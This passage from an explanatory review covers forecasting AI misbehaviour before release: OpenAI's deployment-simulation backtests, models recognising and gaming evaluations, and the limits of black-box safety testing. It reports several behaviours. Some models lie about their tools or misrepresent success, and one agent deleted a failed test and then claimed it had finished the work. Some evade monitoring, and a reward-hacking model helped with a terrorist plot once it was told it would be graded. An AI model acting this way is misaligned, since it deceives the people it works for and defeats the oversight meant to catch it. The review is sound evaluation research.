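| 20 April, after release but blinded | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, with both errors corrected | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

No version supports the claim about persistence. The March forecasts, the only ones OpenAI could have used in deciding whether to release GPT-5.4, did not clearly beat either baseline. The paper acknowledges that the final result against Challenging Prompts is not confirmatory, because the corrections came after the researchers had seen the outcomes. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's public summary, compares the method with persistence only for categories whose rates changed a lot.

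### How close the forecasts came

These are the blinded forecasts for seven of the 20 categories, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
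| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on lying about tools, where the rate more than tripled and the forecast was only 4% too low. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was so far below GPT-5.2's rate that, had it been right, the behaviour would have almost disappeared. Instead, the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

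The researchers compared how well deployment simulation and Challenging Prompts, the baseline, predicted the direction of change over three releases. In 13 cases, the rate for a category of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the baseline's six misses were on extremism, where it had found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the baseline in seven. Nine of the 13 cases are retrospective. For GPT-5.4 alone, deployment simulation was right in all four cases and the baseline in two. On the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation was right eight times and the baseline nine, both close to chance.

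Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and outcome on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. As with benchmark scores, a wide range of values raises the correlation, and the published GPT-5.4 rates run from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000. The blinded forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of 0.88 with the outcomes, compared with 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of roughly 1.5 for both.

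### Why persistence was hard to beat

Persistence is wrong only by the amount that the rate changes. A simulation has errors even when nothing changes, for instance because its web search behaves differently from the real one. If these errors typically amount to a factor of 1.5, the simulation will tend to beat persistence only in categories that change by more than that. The results roughly fit this pattern. Deployment simulation missed by a smaller factor than persistence in three of the nine categories that changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and in eight of the 11 that changed by at least that much.

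This comparison favours the simulation, because the categories that changed most are by definition those where persistence did worst. Before a release, an evaluator doesn't know which rates will change and can see only where the forecast differs from the old rate. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the two differ by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The forecast was closer to the outcome in four of them, and the old rate in the other four. An evaluator choosing between them in March 2026 would have done no better by trusting the simulation, though one release is too little evidence to settle the matter.

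The registered test used a different measure of error. If K of N real replies contain the misbehaviour and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

Lower is better, and the score is lowest when p equals the real rate, K/N. Under this rule, missing by a given factor raises the score about ten times as much if the behaviour is ten times as common. Three categories therefore decided the comparison with persistence. Deployment simulation did much worse than persistence on invented facts and calculator hacking but much better on lying about tools, and the differences in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. A test that depends so much on three categories is weak evidence in either direction, so it doesn't show that persistence is better.

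Deployment simulation can also predict a change, which a persistence forecast cannot do. It predicted the rise in lying about tools, but its forecast for calculator hacking was falsely reassuring.

### Errors from the simulation and from changed conversations

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because people start having different conversations. Williams and colleagues separated the two with another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied again to conversations from its own users. If A is the misbehaviour rate in that run, then

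forecast / real rate = (A / real rate) × (forecast / A).

In the first ratio, the model and the users are the same, so any difference comes from the simulated environment. In the second, the model and the environment are the same, so any difference comes from the conversations. Suppose the real rate is 30, A is 10 and the forecast is 15. The simulated environment cut the rate to a third, the older conversations multiplied it by 1.5, and the forecast is therefore half the real rate.

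Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers think the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, and they have since corrected this.

An evaluator can detect some of this error before release by running the simulation on the old model, whose real rates are known. For GPT-5.2, the simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000, while the real rate was 56.0. Scaling GPT-5.4's harassment forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, closer to the real rate of 63.4. But the same correction lowers the forecast for sexual content from 92.1 to 81.4, further from the real rate of 110.2, so it isn't reliable for every category.

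The small error from changed conversations was measured over an ordinary update, with replayed conversations from December and January and real ones from March, all from the same product. Even so, misbehaviour rates varied considerably from week to week. For the typical category, they varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing its standing instructions to the models during these periods. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available instead of a sample from several months.

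### Finding kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was counting

A forecast that covers 20 categories of misbehaviour will miss any new category. The audit in step three is meant to find new ones, and the one clear test of it was calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers found this behaviour when they audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so the audit would have revealed it before the real release. However, they already knew about the behaviour and it was fairly common, which made it easier to find than a rare, unknown one.

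The prediction for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, or about 20 times in 700,000. The audit of real conversations found none. Counting the prediction as a success assumes that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times, and one known example gives only limited support for that assumption.

### A public substitute for private conversations

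Outside evaluators can't repeat this work directly because they don't have OpenAI's conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users agreed to let them publish the transcripts.

Forecasts from WildChat conversations were less accurate than forecasts from recent private conversations, missing the real rates by an average factor of 2.44 rather than 1.75. They were still informative, correctly predicting which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning. On misalignment categories, the average error was a factor of 3.1 when the reasoning was hidden from the grader and 2.5 when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

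Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Misbehaviour rates on WildChat and in real use had a correlation of 0.65. When the models were ranked within each category by both rates, the average rank correlation was 0.57. The WildChat rates therefore reflected some of the differences between models, as well as the differences between common and rare behaviour. GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often on WildChat as in real use.

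The forecasts were much worse for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 3.6 they give for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, though a few extreme cases may affect one average much more than the other. In either case, WildChat is a poor basis for forecasting how agents will behave. About 67% of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

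Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers. Eleven of these models had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating long artificial scenarios that probe for serious misconduct. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising for such different tests, and the researchers are unsure how to explain it. The WildChat test may measure something that extends to serious misconduct, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as poor judgement about what to refuse. The comparison includes no real misbehaviour rates from the other developers, so it isn't a backtest.

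### Agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of requests to read files, run programs or contact other computers, and the results depend on the state of the files and computers at the time. The evaluator can't simply connect an unreleased model to live systems, because the model might do the damage the test is supposed to predict.

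Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the results of these requests. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past requests and results, and read-only versions of network services. When the new model repeated a request from the original session, the simulator could return the recorded result.

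In a test of realism, a judge saw a real ending and a simulated ending of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all the extra help. Guessing at random would give 50%. However, the judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might notice flaws it missed.

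A realistic environment also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones, which suggests the environment was accurate enough for that model. The researchers then used the method to forecast rates for GPT-5.5, which misbehaved more in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare these forecasts with what GPT-5.5 later did. The recordings also become less useful the more a new model's approach differs from the old one's.

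Forecasts based on old conversations are limited when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't. People don't ask a model to work alone for two days if it loses track after an hour, so the old conversations contain no such requests to test the new model on. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model can do.

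OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a change of this kind. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw new failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. It suspended access, then built new evaluations from those failures. The case shows that a model's ability to keep working for longer can itself produce misbehaviour that earlier tests didn't cover, although it isn't a backtest of deployment simulation.

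### When the model recognises the test

Even when a test uses the right tasks, its results may not carry over to real use, because the model may recognise the test and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

By 2025 models were already good at telling tests from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which nine models sorted 1,000 transcripts into the two categories. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. The models also labelled too many transcripts as tests.

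Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

| Setting | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
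|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Simulated conversations are much closer to real use than ordinary tests on all three measures. This is one of the paper's stronger results because the differences are far too large to be due to chance or a slightly faulty grader. However, the first column shows only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it was thinking about tests while it worked. The copy that classified the transcripts relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

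Averages over groups of tests can also mislead. One test, about sabotaging safety evaluations, accounted for more than half of the samples in the scheming group and nearly all the mentions of being tested. GPT-5.2 never mentioned being tested in eight of the group's 15 tests.

The last two columns depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they miss any recognition of being tested that it doesn't write down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it studied almost never mentioned being tested, and warns that monitoring their output would miss a model that acts on unstated awareness. The rates may also be out of date, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary from November 2026.

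Even in a deployment simulation, inconsistencies in simulated tool results can reveal to a model that its surroundings are artificial, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges. As newer models get better at noticing these inconsistencies, they may recognise simulations that seemed realistic to earlier models.

### Worse behaviour in the test than in real use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved worse in an OpenAI safety evaluation than in similar situations in real use. This is the reverse of the natural worry that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards. The evaluation tests whether an agent respects a warning it comes across during a task. The real cases came from Codex sessions with identifying details removed.

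Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models respected warnings less often in the evaluation than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. It also reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of evaluation cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

Recognising that they are being tested doesn't by itself explain the models' lower scores. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were being evaluated, performance didn't change significantly. Telling them the evaluation's correct objective raised success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

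Success also varied with what the model thought the evaluation was testing. The overall success rate was 46.1%, according to Infobae. It was 61.3% when the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a file or web page to take control of an agent, which should ignore them. A model that expects such an attack may mistake a genuine warning for a trick and ignore it too.

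Changes in these guesses could alter a score even if a model's conduct in real use stayed the same. If every model made one of these two guesses and succeeded at the corresponding rate, a model that guessed wrong 20% of the time would score 53.6%, and one that guessed wrong 60% of the time would score 38.2%. An evaluator who saw this 15-point fall might conclude that the second model was less careful, when it had only misread the test more often.

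A gap like this can also have a simpler cause, which is that the evaluation cases only approximately match the real ones. The warnings in the evaluation may have been harder to interpret, or obeying them may have meant giving up more. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this an evaluation-deployment mismatch. A model can believe a test is real and still behave differently later because the test posed a different task. Hsu and Arnesen's experiment with stated objectives is good evidence that a model's interpretation affects its score, but it doesn't show how much of the 10 to 37 points comes from interpretation and how much from mismatched cases.

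### The gap can run in either direction

In other tests, evaluation awareness improved models' behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when this awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. In those cases, the test would make a model look safer than it is.

The apparent conflict makes sense if behaviour depends on what the model thinks the evaluator wants. A model has a reason to be honest if it suspects a test of its honesty, but a reason to finish the task by any means if it suspects a test of its skill. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay from 2026, describes an experiment at Anthropic that fits this explanation. Researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. It still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but the researchers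 could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

Some support also comes from a model that OpenAI didn't build. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* studied Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on a safety dataset called FORTRESS. When the model treated a request in its reasoning as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. An evaluator who records only whether a model noticed the test would miss this difference.

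Evaluators therefore need to know how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often it happens. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. Without knowing whether this made the model behave better or worse, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the safety scores up or down.

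### The order of the models

In its December post, OpenAI adds that models with better scores in the evaluation still tended to do better in real use. The scores therefore gave some information about how the models ranked, even though they were inaccurate about the level of success.

An evaluator can't correct the scores by adding a fixed amount, because the gap between evaluation and real use varies by up to 27 points across models. This variation can also make the ranking wrong. A model that scores 60% in the evaluation and has the smallest gap will respect about 70% of warnings in real use, while one that scores 45% and has the largest gap will respect about 82%. With only six models, a rank correlation must also reach about 0.83 to have a probability below 5% of arising by chance, and OpenAI's post doesn't report the correlation. A developer could reasonably use such a test to notice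 that a new version is much worse than the last one, but not to choose between two models with similar scores.

### Who can check these results

OpenAI produced nearly all of this evidence about its own models. It chose the categories, built the graders, ran the simulations and measured the outcomes. It also published the failed comparison with persistence, the 21-fold error and its researchers' own mistakes, which makes the paper more credible. But outsiders can't recalculate the real misbehaviour rates, and they would need OpenAI's private data to score even a forecast made from WildChat.

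Public records of real use could fill part of this gap. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, drawn from a public dataset and Transluce's own work. Zhang found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. Zhang made no forecast, so the study doesn't replicate deployment simulation. But an independent group could replay sessions like these with a newer model, publish the expected rates and later compare them with the rates in new public sessions.

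## What a passed backtest can show about an untested shift

A model may pass every backtest an evaluator can run and still meet a shift that none of them covered. The backtest results are evidence about that shift only if something connects it to the tested conditions. Liu argues in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (2026) that test results alone can't establish this connection, however many there are.

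### Two models with the same test results

Suppose a company is testing two agents that handle complaints and can pay refunds. Every test case involves a refund of less than $500, and both agents handle all of these cases perfectly. When a customer asks for more than $1,000, one agent asks a manager and the other pays without asking. The tests can't produce such a request, so it lies outside their support. The two agents therefore produce the same test records with the same probabilities, and any approval rule based on these records will approve the unsafe agent as often as the safe one, no matter how many more tests of this kind the company runs.

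If the tests reach the bad cases with a small probability ε, the chance that m independent tests include at least one is 1 − (1 − ε)^m. Liu shows that detection then takes on the order of 1/ε tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a more exact figure. To keep the chance of missing every bad case below η, the evaluator needs at least

m = ln(1/η)/ε

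tests. If one test in 10,000 involves a large refund, a 95% chance of seeing one takes about 30,000 tests. If the unsafe agent pays without asking only half the time, the evaluator needs about 60,000.

Srivastava also calculates how wrong an estimate of risk must be when tests rarely reach the bad cases. Suppose only one in 10,000 of a self-driving car's test drives is in snow, but half of one customer's trips are. Two cars are identical except that one makes serious errors on 20% of snowy trips and the other makes none. After 1,000 test drives, any method of estimating the error rate on this customer's trips will be off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average for one of the two cars.

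Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help if the bad inputs are effectively random, but Srivastava proves that such inputs are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. For failures to be rare in tests and common in use, either the conditions of use must differ systematically from the tests, as they do for the customer in the snow, or someone must know a secret input that triggers the failure. This narrows the problem, because an evaluator who knows where the customers live can test in snow.

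The argument shows only that an unsafe twin is possible, not that training will produce one. Someone could make the same argument about a bridge or a medicine, since no test covers every condition. *The limits of black box evaluations two hypotheticals* is a forum post that uses deliberately unrealistic examples. It asks readers who "know" that the examples don't apply to current models to examine how they know. A good answer needs information beyond the test results, such as how developers trained the model.

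### Underspecification and goal misgeneralisation

Ordinary training produces models that perform alike in tests but differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

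One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which infected people infect others and γ the rate at which they recover. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − γ. With invented numbers, an epidemic with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 grows at the same early rate as one with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, so data from the first weeks fit both equally well. The share of the population infected at the peak is

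1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = β/γ.

Infections peak at 15% in the first epidemic and 30% in the second. More data from the early weeks would give a more precise estimate of β − γ but would not distinguish the two epidemics.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Image classifiers with nearly equal accuracy on the ordinary test varied much more on distorted images. Networks that detect diabetic eye disease agreed closely on images from familiar cameras but less closely on images from a type of camera absent from training. In a larger example, Teney and colleagues later tested models on tissue samples and found that those with similar scores at the training hospitals differed widely at a new one.

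In goal misgeneralisation, a model keeps its skills under a shift but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agents still jumped over obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had required the same behaviour in every training level, so nobody could have told from scores on those levels which goal the agents had learned.

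Putting the coin elsewhere in even a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much less common. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained agents on levels selected because the agent was performing far below what was possible there. This made agents in simple grid worlds more likely to learn the intended goal, though not in every case. The method is limited to levels that the level generator can produce, so someone must still build a generator that can move the coin.

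An evaluator can expose such a gap by changing one condition at a time. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) considers agents whose developers delete written guidance that no longer seems necessary. In its example, someone asks an agent to share a camera's video stream. If the resident has agreed in every test case, an agent that checks for consent gets the same score as one that doesn't, and the developers may delete the instruction to check. The paper proposes pairing each request with an otherwise identical one in which the resident has not agreed. One such pair is enough to distinguish the two agents, but the method only works for conditions that evaluators think to vary.

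### How many shifts the model has passed

Large test sets can make a record look stronger than it is. Suppose the complaint-sorting model has been tried in five new countries, with 1,000 complaints from each. Its accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation of six points between countries. An evaluator who pools all 5,000 complaints would calculate a standard error of about 0.6 points, but that figure describes only the average for these five countries. For a sixth country drawn from the same pool, a forecast of 80% would typically miss by about 6.6 points. Testing 10,000 complaints from each country would barely change that error, because the sample size that matters is five, the number of countries.

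The same applies when the evaluator records only whether the model passed. Shifts are exchangeable if their order carries no information, as when someone draws them at random from one large pool. If a model fails on a share q of the shifts in the pool, it passes k of them in a row with probability (1 − q)^k. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/k).

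| Shifts passed, with no failures | Upper bound on the chance of failing the next |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These are upper limits, not best guesses. After ten passes, an evaluator who started by treating every value of q as equally likely would put the chance of failure at 1 in 12 (8%). But that estimate depends on the starting assumption, and the data don't exclude 26%. One failure among ten shifts raises the upper limit to 39%.

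When there are failures, the evaluator can use the Clopper-Pearson limit, the general form of this calculation. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses it to bound how often simulated control agents exceed their safety budget, with 100 episodes per setting. If none of the 100 episodes exceeded the budget, the upper bound on that rate would be 3% for further episodes under the same conditions. But the 100 episodes would count as one pass in the table, because they share one set of conditions. The cyclone experiment likewise tested 20 storms but only one kind of gap in the training data.

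Real crises are too rare to give a useful bound. At one severe crisis every five years, collecting 59 would take almost 300 years. Adding more series from the same years doesn't help much, since the ten stock indices in Poudel's study went through many of the same crises. Suppose 20 tested shifts fall into four families, and a model always passes or fails a whole family together. Passing all 20 then counts as passing only four, so the bound is 53% rather than 14%.

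Crises aren't exchangeable either, because people respond to them. Banks and regulators changed their rules after 2008, which made a repeat of that crisis less likely, and the next worldwide shock was a pandemic. Developers also correct the failures that a crisis exposes, so the next crisis rarely tests the same model. Crises that left usable data are also overrepresented in the available record. Evaluators can partly compensate by choosing unusually severe tests, which make a clean record stronger evidence than the formula implies, but this helps only if the next crisis is severe in the same respect.

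### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Evaluators can sometimes forecast a failure that never occurred in testing by measuring how close the model came to it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this for prompts that are each very unlikely to produce a harmful reply.

1. For each test prompt, measure its elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply shows the harmful behaviour. The evaluator can sample many replies, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful reply directly.
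2. Convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts. In a deployment with 100,000 prompts, the riskiest one should be about as risky as a one-in-100,000 prompt.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. The exponent of ten goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two thirds. Applying it twice more gives an exponent of about −1.8, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce the harmful reply about 1.7% of the time.

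Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them and checked the forecasts against up to 90,000 others. For the riskiest prompt, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Forecasts that are too low can give false reassurance, and the method's were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores. In forecasting the share of prompts that would exceed a given risk, the method was off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of 2,000 or more.

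Most of these tests used the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but isn't the same as the probability that the model gives useful instructions. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies, 75% of the method's predictions of when the riskiest prompt's p would exceed one half were correct. On multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, its worst-case forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

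This doesn't contradict Liu's result, because the method adds the assumption that the riskiest prompts continue the pattern of the less risky ones. It also assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that they study only a change in the number of prompts, not in their kind, and that real attackers may adapt to the model. The method therefore extrapolates beyond the sampled prompts, but only to prompts that the same distribution could produce.

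#### When the line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that if a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test set, all the test scores come from the common kinds, and the line describes only those. They tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true worst probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

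The error can also go the other way. In tests with 5,000 prompts and five other measures, such as reply length, the forecasts were too high on average for four of the five. A probability can't exceed one and replies have a maximum length, so scores may level off where the line keeps rising. An evaluator therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed safety margin.

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly divide a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the first to forecast failures in the second, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They block adjustments that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a small language model must keep a password secret, this cut the typical forecast error from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.3 on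 passwords it had not trained on. It also made the worst leaks far less likely.

They then created a shift between the two sets by putting only the mildest family of attacks on the password in the test set and the other four in the deployment set. The mean squared error of the original model's forecasts rose from 3.08 to 13.83, which means a typical error of about 3.7 orders of magnitude. After training with the same division of attacks, the mean squared error fell to 0.455, or a typical error of about 0.7 orders of magnitude. A simple correction learned from the training passwords achieved much of this gain without changing the model, reducing the mean squared error to 1.184.

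Schwarzer and Niekum state that this experiment "does not test an unforeseen shift", because training used samples of the attacks expected in deployment. They also prove that two distributions can be close by two common measures of distance and yet produce an arbitrarily large error in a large enough deployment. The difference may lie entirely among the rare prompts that cause the worst failures.

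### Substitute shifts

Some conditions can't be tested directly because nobody can mark the answers, or because a failure would do real damage. For example, a developer may want to know whether a method for training honesty will still work on questions beyond any human expert. One approach is to try the method on a substitute shift where the answers are known, such as training a model on questions that a ten-year-old can check and testing it on questions that only a specialist can. This tests the safety method, and the hope is that success on several such shifts will be some evidence of how the method will perform on the shift that can't be tested.

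The best-known early collection is *Generalization Analogies*, by Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023). They built 69 shifts in eight categories for reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Ordinary fine-tuning often trained the reward models to score something other than instruction-following, such as how closely the text resembled internet text. Methods that used the models' internal representations did better but still often failed. The researchers combined the 15 hardest shifts into a benchmark called GENIES.

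If the shifts were exchangeable, a method that passed all 69 would have an upper bound of 4% on its chance of failing the next one. If the shifts in each category tended to pass or fail together, the effective number of shifts would be closer to eight, and the bound would be 31%. Neither bound would apply to questions beyond human experts, because the pool contains only shifts that people could mark.

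The analogy therefore needs its own justification. Engineers who test model aircraft in wind tunnels have a theory of which quantities must match between the model and the real aircraft, such as the ratio of the air's inertia to its viscosity. Nobody has a comparable theory for honesty training. One obvious similarity is not enough. In the cyclone experiment, training on winter storms with equally low pressure did not prepare a model for tropical cyclones.

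There are also specific reasons to expect tested and untested shifts to differ. Pretraining data includes a lot of specialist writing, so specialist questions may not be a real shift for a language model. But no text contains the answers to questions that no human can answer. Substitutes for deception have a similar weakness. Researchers can plant a hidden trigger in a model and test whether a detection method finds it, but if most planted triggers are simple patterns, a method that searches for simple patterns will score well without being much use against a model that learned to deceive on its own.

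Evaluators can partly test the analogy by choosing the best safety method on seven of the eight categories and checking whether it is also the best on the eighth. If it isn't, they have little reason to trust the same inference for a more distant shift. If it is, this shows that success transfers between shifts that people can mark. Even close substitutes can fall short, as the two re-creations of the CIFAR-10 test did.

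### Stating and checking the assumptions

In Liu's account, behavioural tests still find faults and estimate risk within the distribution they sample. Using them to support a claim about deployment requires a bridge assumption, a stated premise that links the tested situations to the untested ones. Liu lists several sources of such a link, and the refund agent can illustrate three.

- Support expansion adds the missing cases. The evaluator tests requests for more than $1,000.
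- A structural restriction removes the possibility of the bad outcome. The payment system blocks any large refund that a manager hasn't approved, whatever the agent does.
- Trusted non-behavioural evidence comes from something other than the agent's actions, such as its internal activity.

The last is hard to obtain for a shift that hasn't happened. Srivastava calculates how many samples an evaluator needs when a probe of a model's internals gives imperfect information about whether the model is in its unsafe mode. The calculation assumes the evaluator can draw inputs from deployment, but inputs from a new kind of shift don't exist until it happens.

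*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with explicit assumptions. An organisation runs a coding agent, and a second model scores the risk of each command. The organisation wants to refuse commands above some score and let the agent try again. It wants to estimate, using records from before the change, how much harm would remain under the new rule.

Suppose the organisation has 1,000 recorded sessions. In 990 of them no command exceeds the limit, so the rule would have changed nothing, and five of these sessions contained harm. In the other ten, the rule would have refused a command. The records contain no such refusal, so anywhere from none to all ten of these sessions could have ended in harm, and the rate under the new rule is between 0.5% and 1.5%. If the organisation accepts up to 2%, it can decide from the records alone. If it accepts only 1%, it must find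 out more about those ten sessions, for instance by restoring the files as they were at the refusal and running the agent from there.

In the paper's experiment, 7,200 recorded sessions could not settle the decision for either of two such rules. Rerunning only the sessions each rule would have interrupted led to the same decisions as a live test and took about half as many calls to the agent.

These results depend on two assumptions that the old records can't establish. The first is that everything else stays the same, including the model behind a fixed product name. The second is that the agent doesn't act differently because it knows about the new rule. Zhao and colleagues tested the second by announcing a rule in the agent's instructions, and the predictions no longer matched the live runs. An assumption is easier to rely on when evaluators can deliberately break it like this, because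 they learn how much the results depend on it.

Other assumptions can be checked only after release. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about ordinary software. Engineers can prove that a component works if its surroundings behave in a certain way, but they can't know how the surroundings will behave until the component is in place. The paper therefore proposes programs that watch for violations of these assumptions. Such programs would alert the complaints company if messages became longer or arrived in a new language, but not if only the right answers changed.

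### Which decisions the evidence settles

An evaluator can also ask whether the evidence is enough for a particular decision, rather than whether the model is safe in general. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) defines evidence as complete for a decision if the right action is the same for any two candidates with the same evidence. The two refund agents have the same test results, but the company should allow only one of them to pay refunds of unlimited size. The results are therefore incomplete for that decision, although they may be complete for deciding whether to allow refunds below $500.

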